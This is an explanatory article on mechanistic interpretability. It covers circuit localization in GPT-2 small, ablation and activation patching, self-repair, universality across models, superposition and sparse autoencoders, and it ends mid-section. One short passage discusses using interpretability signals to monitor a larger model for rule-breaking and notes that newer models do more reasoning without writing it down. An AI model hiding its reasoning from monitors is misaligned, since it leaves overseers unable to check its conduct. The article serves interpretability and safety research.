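# Localized circuits and distributed computation: do findings about a few layers or heads hold across language models?

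## What does it mean to locate a behavior inside a language model?

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a neural network computes its answers by examining the numbers inside the network as well as its inputs and outputs. Much of this research tries to locate behaviors. A researcher picks something a language model does reliably, such as continuing a repeated phrase or choosing the right name to end a sentence, and searches for the parts of the model that produce it. These are often just one layer or a handful of the model's many attention heads. Each finding usually comes from a single model. Whether such findings hold in other models is still an open question, and the evidence so far varies by behavior.

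### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that reads a text and gives a score to every possible next piece of it. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a convenient example because researchers have studied its internals so often. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it usually continues with "Mary". One of the first circuit studies of a language model used sentences of this kind, according to the survey *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024).

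The model first cuts this sentence into fourteen tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It then looks up a vector for each token (a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small), and that vector is the starting state of the residual stream at that position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. Every later part of the model reads from the stream and adds its result back to it, while the stream itself does no processing.

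Those parts come in layers. GPT-2 small has 12, and each contains 12 attention heads followed by one MLP block. An attention head moves information between positions. At the final "to", a head compares the vector there with the vectors at that position and all the earlier ones, and gives each position a weight, so that the weights add up to one. It then takes a transformed version of what it finds at the heavily weighted positions and adds that to the residual stream at "to". In symbols, the head's output at position $i$ is

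$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$, $A_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are learned matrices. Elhage and colleagues draw attention to a separation in this formula: $A$ settles where the head looks, and the product $W_O W_V$ settles what it copies from there. In the example sentence the heads have an indispensable job, since nothing else in the model can carry "Mary" from the second position to the last.

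An MLP block works on one position at a time and cannot see the others. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers (these are the neurons), and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the original length. Writing $a^l$ for the summed output of the heads in layer $l$ and $f^l$ for the output of its MLP block, the residual stream after that layer is

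$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + a^{l} + f^{l}$$

After the twelfth layer, the model compares the vector at the last position with a learned vector for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary. Each comparison gives that token a score, called a logit, and tokens with higher logits are more likely to come next.

Every step adds to the vector, so the final vector is a sum, and so is any score the model computes from it. If we ignore some constant offsets and a normalization step that rescales the vector, the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John" splits exactly into 157 terms: one for each of the 144 heads, one for each of the 12 MLP blocks and one for the starting vector. Searching for a behavior's location makes sense because of this split, which lets us calculate how much of the preference for "Mary" came from head 9 of layer 10.

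The number can mislead because it leaves out indirect effects. A head in layer 3 might contribute almost nothing to the score directly and still write a signal that a head in layer 9 depends on to copy the right name. To catch such effects, researchers delete a component's contribution (ablation) or replace it with the component's activity on a different input (activation patching), and observe how the answer changes.

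### Circuits, localized behaviors and distributed ones

In this literature, a component is any part of a model that a researcher can intervene on separately, such as a layer, an attention head, an MLP block or a neuron. A circuit is a small set of components and connections that recovers most of a model's performance on one task under a stated test.

The word "circuit" had a narrower meaning when Olah, Cammarata and colleagues introduced it for image-recognition networks in *Zoom In* (2020). Their units were features, which are directions in a network's activity that represent something, such as a curve at a certain angle. A circuit was a set of features, often fewer than a dozen, and the weights connecting them. From the weights in one circuit, they could work out how the network builds a curve detector out of cruder curve and line detectors in the previous layer. Language-model researchers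 later widened the term. Rai and colleagues recount that later studies used the outputs of whole components as units, so a circuit might consist of twenty attention heads and the paths between them. A common set-up treats GPT-2 small as a graph with 156 nodes, one for each of its 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks. Connections in this graph can skip layers, because a component in layer 5 can read whatever a component in layer 2 added to the residual stream. Some studies use a finer division and give the same head a separate node for each position in the text.

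Rai and colleagues distinguish localization, which identifies the components a behavior depends on, from interpretation, which explains what each component does. Researchers can localize a behavior to particular heads without knowing why those heads matter.

A behavior is localized when changing a few components changes it strongly while leaving other behaviors as they were. The second condition matters because a component can be necessary for a behavior without being specific to it. If deleting one MLP block makes GPT-2 small stop preferring "Mary" but also stop producing grammatical English, the deletion doesn't show where the model keeps track of names. A behavior is distributed, or diffuse, when no small set of components controls it. For example, deleting any five heads, or any ten, barely changes the answer.

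Both words also apply to failures, such as a wrong answer that a model gives repeatedly. Circuit studies normally start from tasks the model performs well because, as Rai and colleagues explain, poor performance may mean there is no well-defined mechanism to find. This makes the usual procedure hard to apply to failures. Someone who wants to locate a failure has to look for the intervention that makes it go away.

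Localization is a matter of degree, and it depends on the size of the units studied. An MLP block in GPT-2 small contains 3,072 neurons, so a behavior that one block controls may still involve thousands of neurons. Localization can also differ between adjacent layers of the same network. Olah and colleagues found a neuron that detected cars in one layer of InceptionV1, an image network. The next layer spread the same information over many neurons that mostly detected dogs, an arrangement they named superposition.

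### The universality hypothesis

The discussion so far concerns one model at a time, but *Zoom In* also proposed that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." Olah and colleagues presented this claim, the universality hypothesis, as speculation. It was the third of their three claims about neural networks, which they compared to the three that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept Schwann's first two claims, but his third, about how cells form, was badly wrong.

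Their evidence was thin, and they called it anecdotal. All of it came from image networks rather than language models. They had found two kinds of simple visual feature in several networks of different design: curve detectors, and detectors that respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and smoothness on the other, which help to find the edge of an object against a blurred background. Both also appeared in networks trained on a different collection of images. They had less evidence for circuits. They wrote that a proper demonstration would find matching features over several layers of several models and then show that the same pattern of weights connects them in each. They also warned against relying on correlation, because a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies will respond to many of the same photographs without being the same feature.

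Olah and colleagues explained clearly how much depends on whether universality holds. If it holds in its strongest form, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features", a shared catalogue of parts to consult whenever a new model appears. If it is mostly false, they would have to pick a handful of models that matter to society, study each one separately, and "hope they stop changing every year". Olah and colleagues compared the second case to a biology in which every species had cells with entirely different organelles. People could still study cells, but probably only those of humans and a few domestic animals. They also allowed for intermediate cases, where only some lessons carry over, and they did not think a negative answer would be fatal to the study of circuits.

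*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes two forms of the universality hypothesis. In the strong form, the same features and circuits arise in all models with similar training. In the weak form, models share common principles, but each implements them with somewhat arbitrary parts. To compare the two, the researchers trained small networks on a family of mathematical tasks. In one task, the network receives two ways of reordering five objects and must name the single reordering that has the same effect as doing one after the other. The networks consistently learned to turn each reordering into a matrix, multiply the matrices and read the answer off the product. Several different sets of matrices work for this purpose, and which sets a network used, and how many, varied between training runs. Chughtai and colleagues took this as good evidence for the weak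 form and against the strong one. The result shows that two models with the same task and design can use the same method with different parts, but these networks were tiny and had one narrow task, so it does not show how language models behave.

### Design, family and seed

"Across models" can mean several things, and papers often use the word "architecture" for all of them. Strictly, an architecture is a model's design, which covers the kinds of components it has, how many there are and how they are connected. Models in the same family, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, share a design, a tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), a training recipe and much of their training data. Models that differ only in seed, which sets the random starting point of a training run, have the same design and the same data.

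Confusing architecture with model family leads to wrong explanations. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 have nearly the same design, but Llama 3's tokenizer treats 347 as one token, while Qwen2.5's splits it into three, one per digit. A head that fetches a whole number in Llama 3 would fetch only a digit in Qwen2.5. Suppose someone found an arithmetic circuit in Llama 3, failed to find it in Qwen2.5, and reported that the circuit does not carry over "between architectures". The observation could be correct even if the design did not cause the difference. The opposite mistake is to assume that models in the same family share an architecture. A small and a large Llama model differ in architecture in the strict sense, since the larger one has more layers and heads.

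The baseline for all such comparisons is the variation between models trained from different random seeds. If two runs of the same training recipe produce different circuits, a difference between Llama and Qwen need not come from design or data. The variation between seeds can be large, at least for single neurons. Rai and colleagues cite work by Wes Gurnee and colleagues, who compared GPT-2 models from five seeds and found that only 1–5% of neurons were universal. Training a large model several times is expensive, so such baselines exist mostly for small ones.

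### Small models and the models people use

Across the field, researchers have studied circuits in models much smaller than the ones they most want to understand. Elhage and colleagues developed their account of attention heads using transformers with at most two layers and mostly without MLP blocks, when GPT-3 already had 96 layers with both attention heads and MLP blocks. Even GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards. If circuits are universal, what researchers learned from these models applies to large ones. Otherwise, each new model and each new task needs its own investigation. Chughtai and colleagues conclude that, in that case, researchers should spend less effort dissecting small models by hand and more on automated methods that work directly on the models of real interest.

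Suppose a developer finds a few heads in a small open model whose activity rises just before the model breaks a rule, and wants to monitor a much larger commercial model for the same signal. This works only if the larger model has corresponding heads that do the same job. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes it more urgent to inspect their internal activity directly.

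Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of models' mechanisms, but according to the same update, it has moved much of its effort to work that it expects to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post by Smith and several colleagues, described a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering by Google DeepMind's team. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* is more optimistic, offering the working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. That would make any single model much easier to study, but two fully understandable models could still do the same task with different parts.

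## How do researchers test whether a behavior is localized?

The sentence about Mary and John is the standard test case for methods of locating a behavior. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small completes such sentences and found a circuit of 26 attention heads. They measured the logit difference, which is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the model gave the right name the higher score in 99.3% of them.

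The circuit works in three steps. At the second "John", duplicate token heads detect that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) carry this information to the final "to", where it makes later heads attend less to "John". Name mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Of the other heads, which play smaller parts, some detect the repetition by a longer route, two make the right answer less likely, and eight serve as backups.

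### Direct logit attribution

The cheapest test needs no intervention, only the split of the logit difference into one term per component. For a head, that term is:

$$\text{direct contribution of head } h = \frac{o_h \cdot (u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}})}{\sigma}$$

Here $o_h$ is the head's output at the last position, $u_{\text{Mary}}$ and $u_{\text{John}}$ are the model's learned output vectors for the two names, and $\sigma$ is the factor by which the model rescales the final vector. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) shows that the formula's value matches the effect of deleting the head's output while every other component keeps its original activity.

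It therefore leaves out indirect effects. For example, it is zero for the duplicate token heads, which act at the second "John", even though the name movers depend on them.

### Ablation

Ablation captures indirect effects too, because the rest of the model recomputes after the change. Researchers overwrite a component's activity $a(x)$ on the input $x$ with one of three things:

- zero (zero ablation);
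- its average over a set of reference inputs (mean ablation);
- its activity on another input drawn at random (resample ablation).

Wang and colleagues used averages because zeroing gave noisy results. They averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". Averaging over sentences of the original kind would have preserved the information they wanted to remove, which is that one name occurs twice.

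Zeroing a head's output can cause damage unrelated to the lost information. Suppose a head always adds a value between 8 and 10 in some direction, and later MLP blocks have adapted to values in that range. If a researcher sets the value to 0, those blocks receive an input unlike any in training and may produce nonsense.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate the two kinds of damage, which they call deletion and spoofing. For each component, they search for the constant replacement that harms the model's predictions least. Any further harm from another method must come from spoofing, because the constant already removes all the component's information about the input. For the median component on the Mary-and-John task, this minimum harm was 11.1% of the harm from zeroing, 33.0% of the harm from averaging, and 17.7% of the harm from resampling. By this accounting,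 almost nine-tenths of the harm from zeroing a typical component is an artifact of spoofing.

The choice of ablation method also affects how large a circuit looks. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that the reduced model needs more components to perform well under zero ablation. Two teams studying the same model can therefore find circuits of different sizes if one replaces activations with zero and the other replaces them with their average.

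### Activation patching

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes activation patching as three runs. The clean run uses the original sentence. The corrupted run replaces the second "John" with "Mary", which changes the right answer to "John". The third run uses one of these prompts, but the researcher overwrites part of the model's activity with activity saved from the other prompt's run.

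The overwriting can go in either direction. A restoring patch (also called denoising) puts clean activity into the corrupted run to see whether "Mary" comes back. A corrupting patch (noising) puts corrupted activity into the clean run to see whether "Mary" disappears. Researchers usually normalize the result:

$$s = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

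where $LD$ is the logit difference. A score of 1 means that the patched model behaves as in the clean run, and 0 that it behaves as in the corrupted run.

One of Wang and colleagues' experiments provides numbers for this formula. They took the outputs of four S-inhibition heads from sentences where Mary and John had exchanged roles, and inserted them into the clean run. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to −3.16. The corrupted sentence is an ordinary sentence of the same kind with the names exchanged, so by symmetry its logit difference should be about −3.55. The score is therefore

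$$s = \frac{-3.16 - (-3.55)}{3.55 - (-3.55)} = \frac{0.39}{7.10} \approx 0.055$$

Changing four of the model's 144 heads moves the answer about 95% of the way to the wrong name.

A patch can only reveal components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. In another version of the experiment, Wang and colleagues took the four heads' outputs from "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is still "Mary". The logit difference still fell to −0.99, because the heads mainly transmit where the repeated name first occurred, and in the new sentence that position pointed to the wrong person.

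Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, also warn that a patch that breaks the model can look like a partial success. In the example above, a restoring patch that left the model with no preference between the names would raise the logit difference from −3.55 to 0, for a score of 0.5. To catch this, researchers should check whether the logit for "Mary" rose or the logit for "John" fell.

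Patching can also produce unnatural activity. One older way of corrupting a prompt adds random noise to the vectors of its key tokens. When Zhang and Nanda did this, a head that helps with the task appeared to harm it. In GPT-2 XL, factual recall looked two to five times more concentrated in a few MLP layers when they added noise than when they swapped one name for another. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) measured departures from normal activity for several other common interventions in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Some departures are harmless, and *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) provides test cases with known answers for methods meant to identify the harmful ones.

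### Path patching

An ordinary patch affects everything downstream of it, so it can't show which later component made use of the change. Path patching isolates one connection. To measure how head A influences head B, Wang and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. They run the model on the original sentence and on one with three unrelated names, and save all activity.
2. They run the original sentence again with A's output taken from the other sentence. They hold every other head at its original output and let the MLP blocks recompute.
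3. They record the input that B would now receive.
4. They run the original sentence once more, give B that input, and let everything after B recompute.

The change in logit difference measures the importance of the path from A to B. B can also be the final output, and Wang and colleagues tested those paths first. They found three heads, called name movers, that directly and strongly raised the preference for "Mary". These are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero. The researchers then looked for the heads that determine where the name movers attend and found the four S-inhibition heads. Going back one more step, they found the heads that detect the repeated name.

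Simpler searches miss much of the circuit. Zhang and Nanda patched heads one at a time, kept those with unusually large effects on the logit difference, and found only one of the three name movers.

### Necessity, sufficiency and redundant heads

Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions of patching test different things. A corrupting patch tests whether a component's normal activity is necessary for the behavior, while a restoring patch tests whether the component's clean activity is sufficient to bring the behavior back.

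In a hypothetical model, two heads can each copy "Mary" to the output. The logit difference is 3 if one or both heads work and 0 if neither does. The table compares this model with one that needs both heads.

| Intervention | Logit difference if either head is enough | Logit difference if the model needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one head | 3 | 0 |
| Remove both heads | 0 | 0 |
| Restore one head in the corrupted run | 3 | 0 |
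| Restore both heads in the corrupted run | 3 | 3 |

In the first model, two heads completely control the behavior, but someone who removes heads one at a time will conclude that neither matters, and may even call the behavior distributed. Someone who restores heads one at a time in the second model will make the same mistake. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for a simplified model that each patch can flip a decision on its own even when no single ablation does.

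Real heads can come close to this. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) patched name mover 9.9 in both directions. Restoring it in the corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.575, more than any other head. Corrupting it in the clean run lowered the logit difference by only 0.294, which ranked twelfth. A researcher who measured only the second effect would take the strongest name mover for a minor part.

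### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues found redundancy when they ablated all three name movers at once. Other heads took over, so the logit difference fell by only 5%, although the researchers had expected the behavior to collapse. They selected the eight heads with the largest direct effect after the ablation and named them backup name mover heads, but only four behaved much like the originals.

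Vaidyanathan and colleagues have since revised part of this account. Three of those four lookalikes have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are present, so they are not really compensating for the name movers' absence. Some of the less similar heads do change. When the name movers are removed, head 10.2's contribution rises from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2 goes from harming the answer by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24.

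McGrath and colleagues found the same kind of compensation, known as self-repair, in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated its layers one at a time. For most prompts and layers, the score of the leading answer fell by less than the removed layer's direct contribution. Without compensation, it should have fallen by at least that much, because removing a layer may also disrupt later components. When they removed an important attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more, and late MLP blocks, which normally lower the leading answer's score, lowered it less.

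These effects were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the loss. At that rate, a layer that directly contributes 2 logits would seem to contribute only 0.6 when removed. Wang and colleagues had guessed that backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

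McGrath and colleagues suggest that self-repair may be universal, since it has been found in different models and tasks. If its strength varies between models, though, ablation results are harder to compare. Two models could rely on the same heads for a behavior, but ablation would make the behavior look more diffuse in the model with better backups.

Self-repair also makes whole circuits hard to evaluate. Wang and colleagues' circuit scored well on faithfulness, keeping 87% of the logit difference when they ablated everything outside it. But a simpler circuit without the backup heads scored about as well. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) also shows that repeated searches can return different circuits that work equally well.

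A stricter test, completeness, removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checks whether performance falls equally in both. The circuit passed when Wang and colleagues removed heads at random or by type, but with a targeted search they found sets of heads whose removal left the two as much as 3.09 logits apart. The model evidently has other ways to do the task that the 26 heads do not include.

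### Specificity

General-purpose components can make a behavior look localized when it isn't. For example, a model might have a head G that supplies information every later layer uses, and a head N that only copies names. The intact model is nearly perfect at completing names, adding numbers and matching verbs to their subjects. Removing N makes it fail only at names, while removing G makes it fail at all three tasks. Three research teams that each study one task will all find that removing G destroys the behavior they study, and each may report G as central to its circuit. If a second model has a head like G, someone might conclude that the name-copying circuit is universal, when the two models share only a general-purpose part.

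Ablating a component can hurt performance on a task even when the component isn't specific to that task. GPT-2's first MLP block seems to be an example. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 still performed well on the names task when they ablated any single MLP block except the first. Zhang and Nanda note that the first block strongly affects the model's output whatever the task, so they discount its large scores when they look for where the model recalls facts.

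Activation patching partly guards against mistaking a general-purpose component for one specific to the behavior. If G writes the same thing for both prompts, exchanging its activity changes nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between the two finds components that respond to the person, but not those that only signal that the answer is a country. A general-purpose component will still show up if it processes the word that differs. Repeating the intervention on unrelated tasks tests for this directly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also recommends patching unrelated parts of the model as a control.

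Researchers who claim that a behavior is localized should therefore report the result for each property. "These four heads control the answer" could mean that the model fails without them, that restoring them is enough to recover the answer, or that they affect this task and no other. Redundant heads can be sufficient without being necessary, and G is necessary but also affects other tasks. Even the circuit for Mary and John includes induction heads that also respond strongly to repeated sequences of random tokens, so removing them would probably harm other kinds of copying.

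### When patching single layers does nothing

If a researcher restores each of a model's 32 layers in turn and the right answer never returns, the behavior may be spread over many layers. The patch may also have had no chance of working, either because the two prompts have different numbers of tokens and their positions don't line up, or because the decisive information is at a position the researcher didn't patch.

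When restoring a single layer does not bring back the model's answer, the control is to restore the same positions in all layers at once. If that also fails, the single-layer results are not evidence about where the behavior is. If it succeeds, the procedure works, and the single-layer failures suggest that one layer is not enough. Finding out how many layers the behavior needs takes further tests with small groups of layers.

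Without such tests, calling a behavior "distributed" may only mean that no localized cause was found. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) reports that patching single layers of LLaMA-2 13B had an average effect near zero at every depth. It does not conclude from this that the behavior is distributed, because the method might have missed a localized cause. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) does classify whole models by their patching scores. It calls a model's failures localized if patching repairs more than half of them, and "distributed" or "entangled" if patching repairs fewer than a tenth. The reliability of those last two labels depends on the evidence that patching could have worked.

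### Does a head's effect carry over when another head changes?

Researchers describe circuits by combining many measurements, most of them made by changing one head at a time. In doing so, they assume that a head's effect stays the same when another part of the circuit changes. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, tested this assumption on the S-inhibition heads and name movers in GPT-2 small.

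Let $Y(u,v)$ be the logit difference when an S-inhibition head has output $u$ and a name mover has output $v$, with 0 standing for each head's normal output. The name mover's effect carries over exactly if this quantity is zero:

$$T = Y(u,v) - Y(u,0) - Y(0,v) + Y(0,0)$$

Patching one head at a time generally gives only the last two terms. When a researcher changes the S-inhibition head alone, the name mover recomputes its output, so the experiment never produces the states that the first two terms describe. Kadu and colleagues prove that very different mechanisms can therefore give the same results in every single-head experiment. In an idealized case where connections are linear and explanations are limited to cubic polynomials, such experiments miss 30% of the dimensions of the space of possible explanations when there are two heads, and 71.4% when there are five.

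They then ran the missing experiments. In the median run, $T$ was typically about 0.007 logits, or 2.62% of the name mover's usual effect, but the largest value within a run was often much higher (17.4% in the median run). A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts met both of its size limits for all eight sentence patterns. This suggests that the outputs of the two heads are nearly additive on the tested states.

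This is compatible with the large gap of −2.28 logits that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found for head 9.9. They used the same four-term formula, but changed all of the model's other activity instead of one S-inhibition head. A head's effect can be stable when one other head changes and still depend heavily on the prompt.

Kadu and colleagues could not establish that the published head pairs differ from arbitrary ones. They had planned a comparison with early heads that have no known role in the task, but only 111 of 268 control runs produced interactions large enough to distinguish reliably from rounding error, compared with all 281 runs with the published heads. Since their plan required every criterion to pass, they treat the whole result as exploratory. They had also predicted that a circuit found with either of two kinds of intervention would lose faithfulness under the other, but the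 data did not meet their criterion for that.

The experiment also did not test the S-inhibition heads' main function, which is to change where name movers attend, because Kadu and colleagues fixed the name mover's output. They measured the interaction only in GPT-2 small. They used two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, only to compare how well different patching designs could reveal an interaction.

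## Can one computation be both sparse and distributed?

Every test described so far begins with a list of parts to intervene on, usually layers or attention heads. The choice of list affects whether a computation looks sparse or distributed. The same computation can depend on a single part from one list and on a thousand parts from another, so it can be both.

### One feature in a thousand neurons

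Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons and represents "this text is in French" as a direction to which every neuron contributes equally. Written as a vector of length 1, the direction is

$$d = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1000}}\,(1, 1, \dots, 1)$$

so each neuron accounts for 0.1% of its squared length. In a French text the feature has a strength of 10, which adds about 0.32 to every neuron, and later layers read the strength by projecting the activity onto $d$. If a researcher zeroes one neuron, the reading falls from 10 to 9.99. Zeroing ten neurons lowers it to 9.9. No neuron matters, and neither does any small group of them, so in terms of neurons the feature is distributed.

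The researcher could instead remove the direction by replacing the activity $h$ with $h - (h \cdot d)\,d$. This reduces the reading to exactly 0 and leaves everything the layer represents at right angles to $d$ unchanged, so the feature is completely localized in terms of directions.

Evidence about directions needs careful interpretation, because there are infinitely many to choose from and some control an answer trivially. A model's preference for "Mary" over "John" is the dot product of its final, normalized vector with the difference between the two names' output vectors. Removing the direction of that difference from the final vector gives the two names equal scores in any transformer, whether four heads or four hundred produced the preference. A single controlling direction is more informative if it acts earlier in the computation and removing it leaves other behaviors unchanged.

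### Superposition

Real networks spread features over many neurons. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), adopts a definition that requires the features' directions to overlap and a single decoder (a rule for reading feature values off the activity) to still recover each feature to within a stated tolerance.

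Their smallest example stores two features in one number. Let $f_1$ be 1 if a text is in French and 0 otherwise, let $f_2$ do the same for computer code, and let the network store $h = f_1 - f_2$. A decoder that reads positive values as French and negative values as code is wrong only when both features are present. If each occurs independently in 1% of texts, both appear in about one text in 10,000, and the decoder recovers about 99% of each feature's variance. A linear decoder, which can't cut off values below zero, recovers only 50%, however rare the features are. Someone who tested $h$ with a linear decoder would conclude that it represents both features badly.

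Superposition makes neurons poor units for locating behaviors. When a layer packs many features into few neurons, each neuron responds to several unrelated features. Ablating one neuron weakens all of them slightly, so the behavior under study hardly changes and other behaviors change too.

Removing a feature's direction is cleaner but can also have side effects. Another of the survey's examples places three features in a plane, with their directions 120° apart. Removing the first direction lowers the reading of the second feature from 1 to 0.75. In general, if two directions of length 1 have a dot product of $c$, removing one reduces the other's reading by a fraction $c^2$, so a dot product of 0.1 reduces it by 1%.

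A neuron can respond to several features without superposition. Suppose two features each have their own neuron, and we rotate both feature directions together by 45°. Each neuron now responds to both features, but the directions are still at right angles and the network has lost no information. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much of the mixing in trained models comes from superposition and how much from rotations or other causes.

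### Few layers, few heads, few neurons or few features

"Sparse" can refer to any of these four counts, and a behavior can be sparse by one but not another. The Mary-and-John circuit uses only 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, but those heads are spread across most of the model's 12 layers. The French feature is a single feature in one layer, but it is spread across a thousand neurons. If twenty layers each wrote a small part of it to the residual stream, it would still be one feature, but ablating any single layer would barely affect it.

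The size of a circuit depends on where in the MLP block we measure it. In Llama 3.1 8B, each block has 14,336 neurons, the values just after the nonlinear function. A second matrix then mixes them into 4,096 output coordinates. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared circuits made of neurons with circuits made of output coordinates on matching verbs to their subjects, such as continuing "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" instead of "has". The neuron circuits were about 100 times smaller. This is probably because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with neurons, while nothing comparable ties features to the output coordinates.

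They also changed how they scored each neuron's importance, because the usual method is noisy in deep models. About 200 neurons, counting a neuron separately at each text position, then gave nearly perfect faithfulness. That is less than 0.05% of the model's 458,752 MLP neurons, and a circuit made of sparse autoencoder features needs about as many units. Researchers had believed that neurons can't give small circuits partly because they measured in the wrong place. But both of the study's measures concern this one task, so they don't show whether the same 200 neurons also matter for other tasks.

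Arora and colleagues then asked a chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They traced the answer to 257 neurons and picked out 23 with clear meanings, which fell into six groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states. They could also switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of their 50 questions by rescaling a single "say a capital" neuron. An earlier study had found the same six categories in a different model, using learned features instead of neurons.

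### Neurons that recur between training runs

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) also compared individual neurons in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, the study of five GPT-2 seeds mentioned earlier. They recorded every neuron's activity on 100 million tokens and, for each neuron in one model, found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four. The best of thousands of candidates will correlate somewhat by luck, so they repeated the search after randomly rotating the other models' neurons and subtracted the resulting correlation. They counted a neuron as universal if its average excess correlation was above 0.5, which they acknowledge is an arbitrary threshold.

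In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed the test for universality, compared with 4.16% in GPT-2 small. These neurons usually had clear meanings. One was active when the previous token contained a comma, one was active in medical texts, and one made the model less likely to predict a year. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training and found that universal neurons appear early and that over 80% remain universal later in training. Ablating them significantly worsened the models' predictions.

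The low percentages are weak evidence about whether the models share features. Suppose one model represents French with a single neuron and another uses the direction $d$ from above. If the second model's other features are independent and equally strong, none of its neurons has a correlation above about 0.03 with the French neuron. The search would find no match, although both models represent French perfectly.

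Later studies have therefore compared learned features, even between models as different as Pythia, a transformer, and Mamba, which has no attention heads. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 analysis by Liu and colleagues that supports comparing features. It shows that two networks with identical features can have less similar raw activity than two networks that share only some features.

### The limits of sparse autoencoders

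Most comparisons of features rely on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's activity as a sum of a few directions from a learned list, which can contain more than 100,000. Its training rewards accurate sums and penalizes sums with many terms, but does not measure whether the model uses those directions.

The list of features therefore varies between runs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on the same MLP block of Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed. The runs shared 30% of their features. This matters for universality because, if an autoencoder for Llama and one for Qwen also shared 30% of their features, the mismatch could come entirely from the autoencoders.

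The instability is sometimes milder. Shi and colleagues report that when Leask and colleagues trained two much smaller autoencoders, with 3,072 features each, 94% of the features in the first had a close counterpart in the second. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features tend to lie in a subspace that recurs between runs, which suggests that the runs divide up the same information differently.

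An autoencoder can also split a single signal across many features, making it look distributed. In an experiment by Makelov and colleagues that the survey recounts, the data came from two clusters, yet a randomly constructed list of 1,000 features scored better on the training objective than the best list of two. The same researchers studied GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about Mary and John, and found that an autoencoder split a yes-or-no fact about the names' positions over at least ten features, each active on a small set of prompts with no obvious theme.

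Sometimes a feature does not activate where it should. Chanin and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 2B that activates on words beginning with S, but not on "short". Instead, a more specific feature for "short" indicated the first letter. Ablating that feature lowered the correct letter's score by more than 6 logits relative to the average wrong letter, while ablating any other feature changed this difference by less than 0.5 logits. A researcher who ablated only the general S feature would have concluded that it plays no part in spelling "short".

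Some representations also don't fit a list of single directions. Several models represent the days of the week as points on a circle, and autoencoders tend to split such a curve among many features, each responding to a small part of it. The sum of an autoencoder's features also never reproduces the model's activity exactly. When Ameisen and colleagues traced circuits in an 18-layer model with a related tool, 39% of the weighted influence from input to output passed through the part of the activity that the learned features missed. A circuit traced this way may contain few features and still leave much of the computation unexplained.

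Shi and colleagues stress that these are faults of the tool and its evaluations. These faults do not show that trained models lack features in superposition.

### Models trained with few connections

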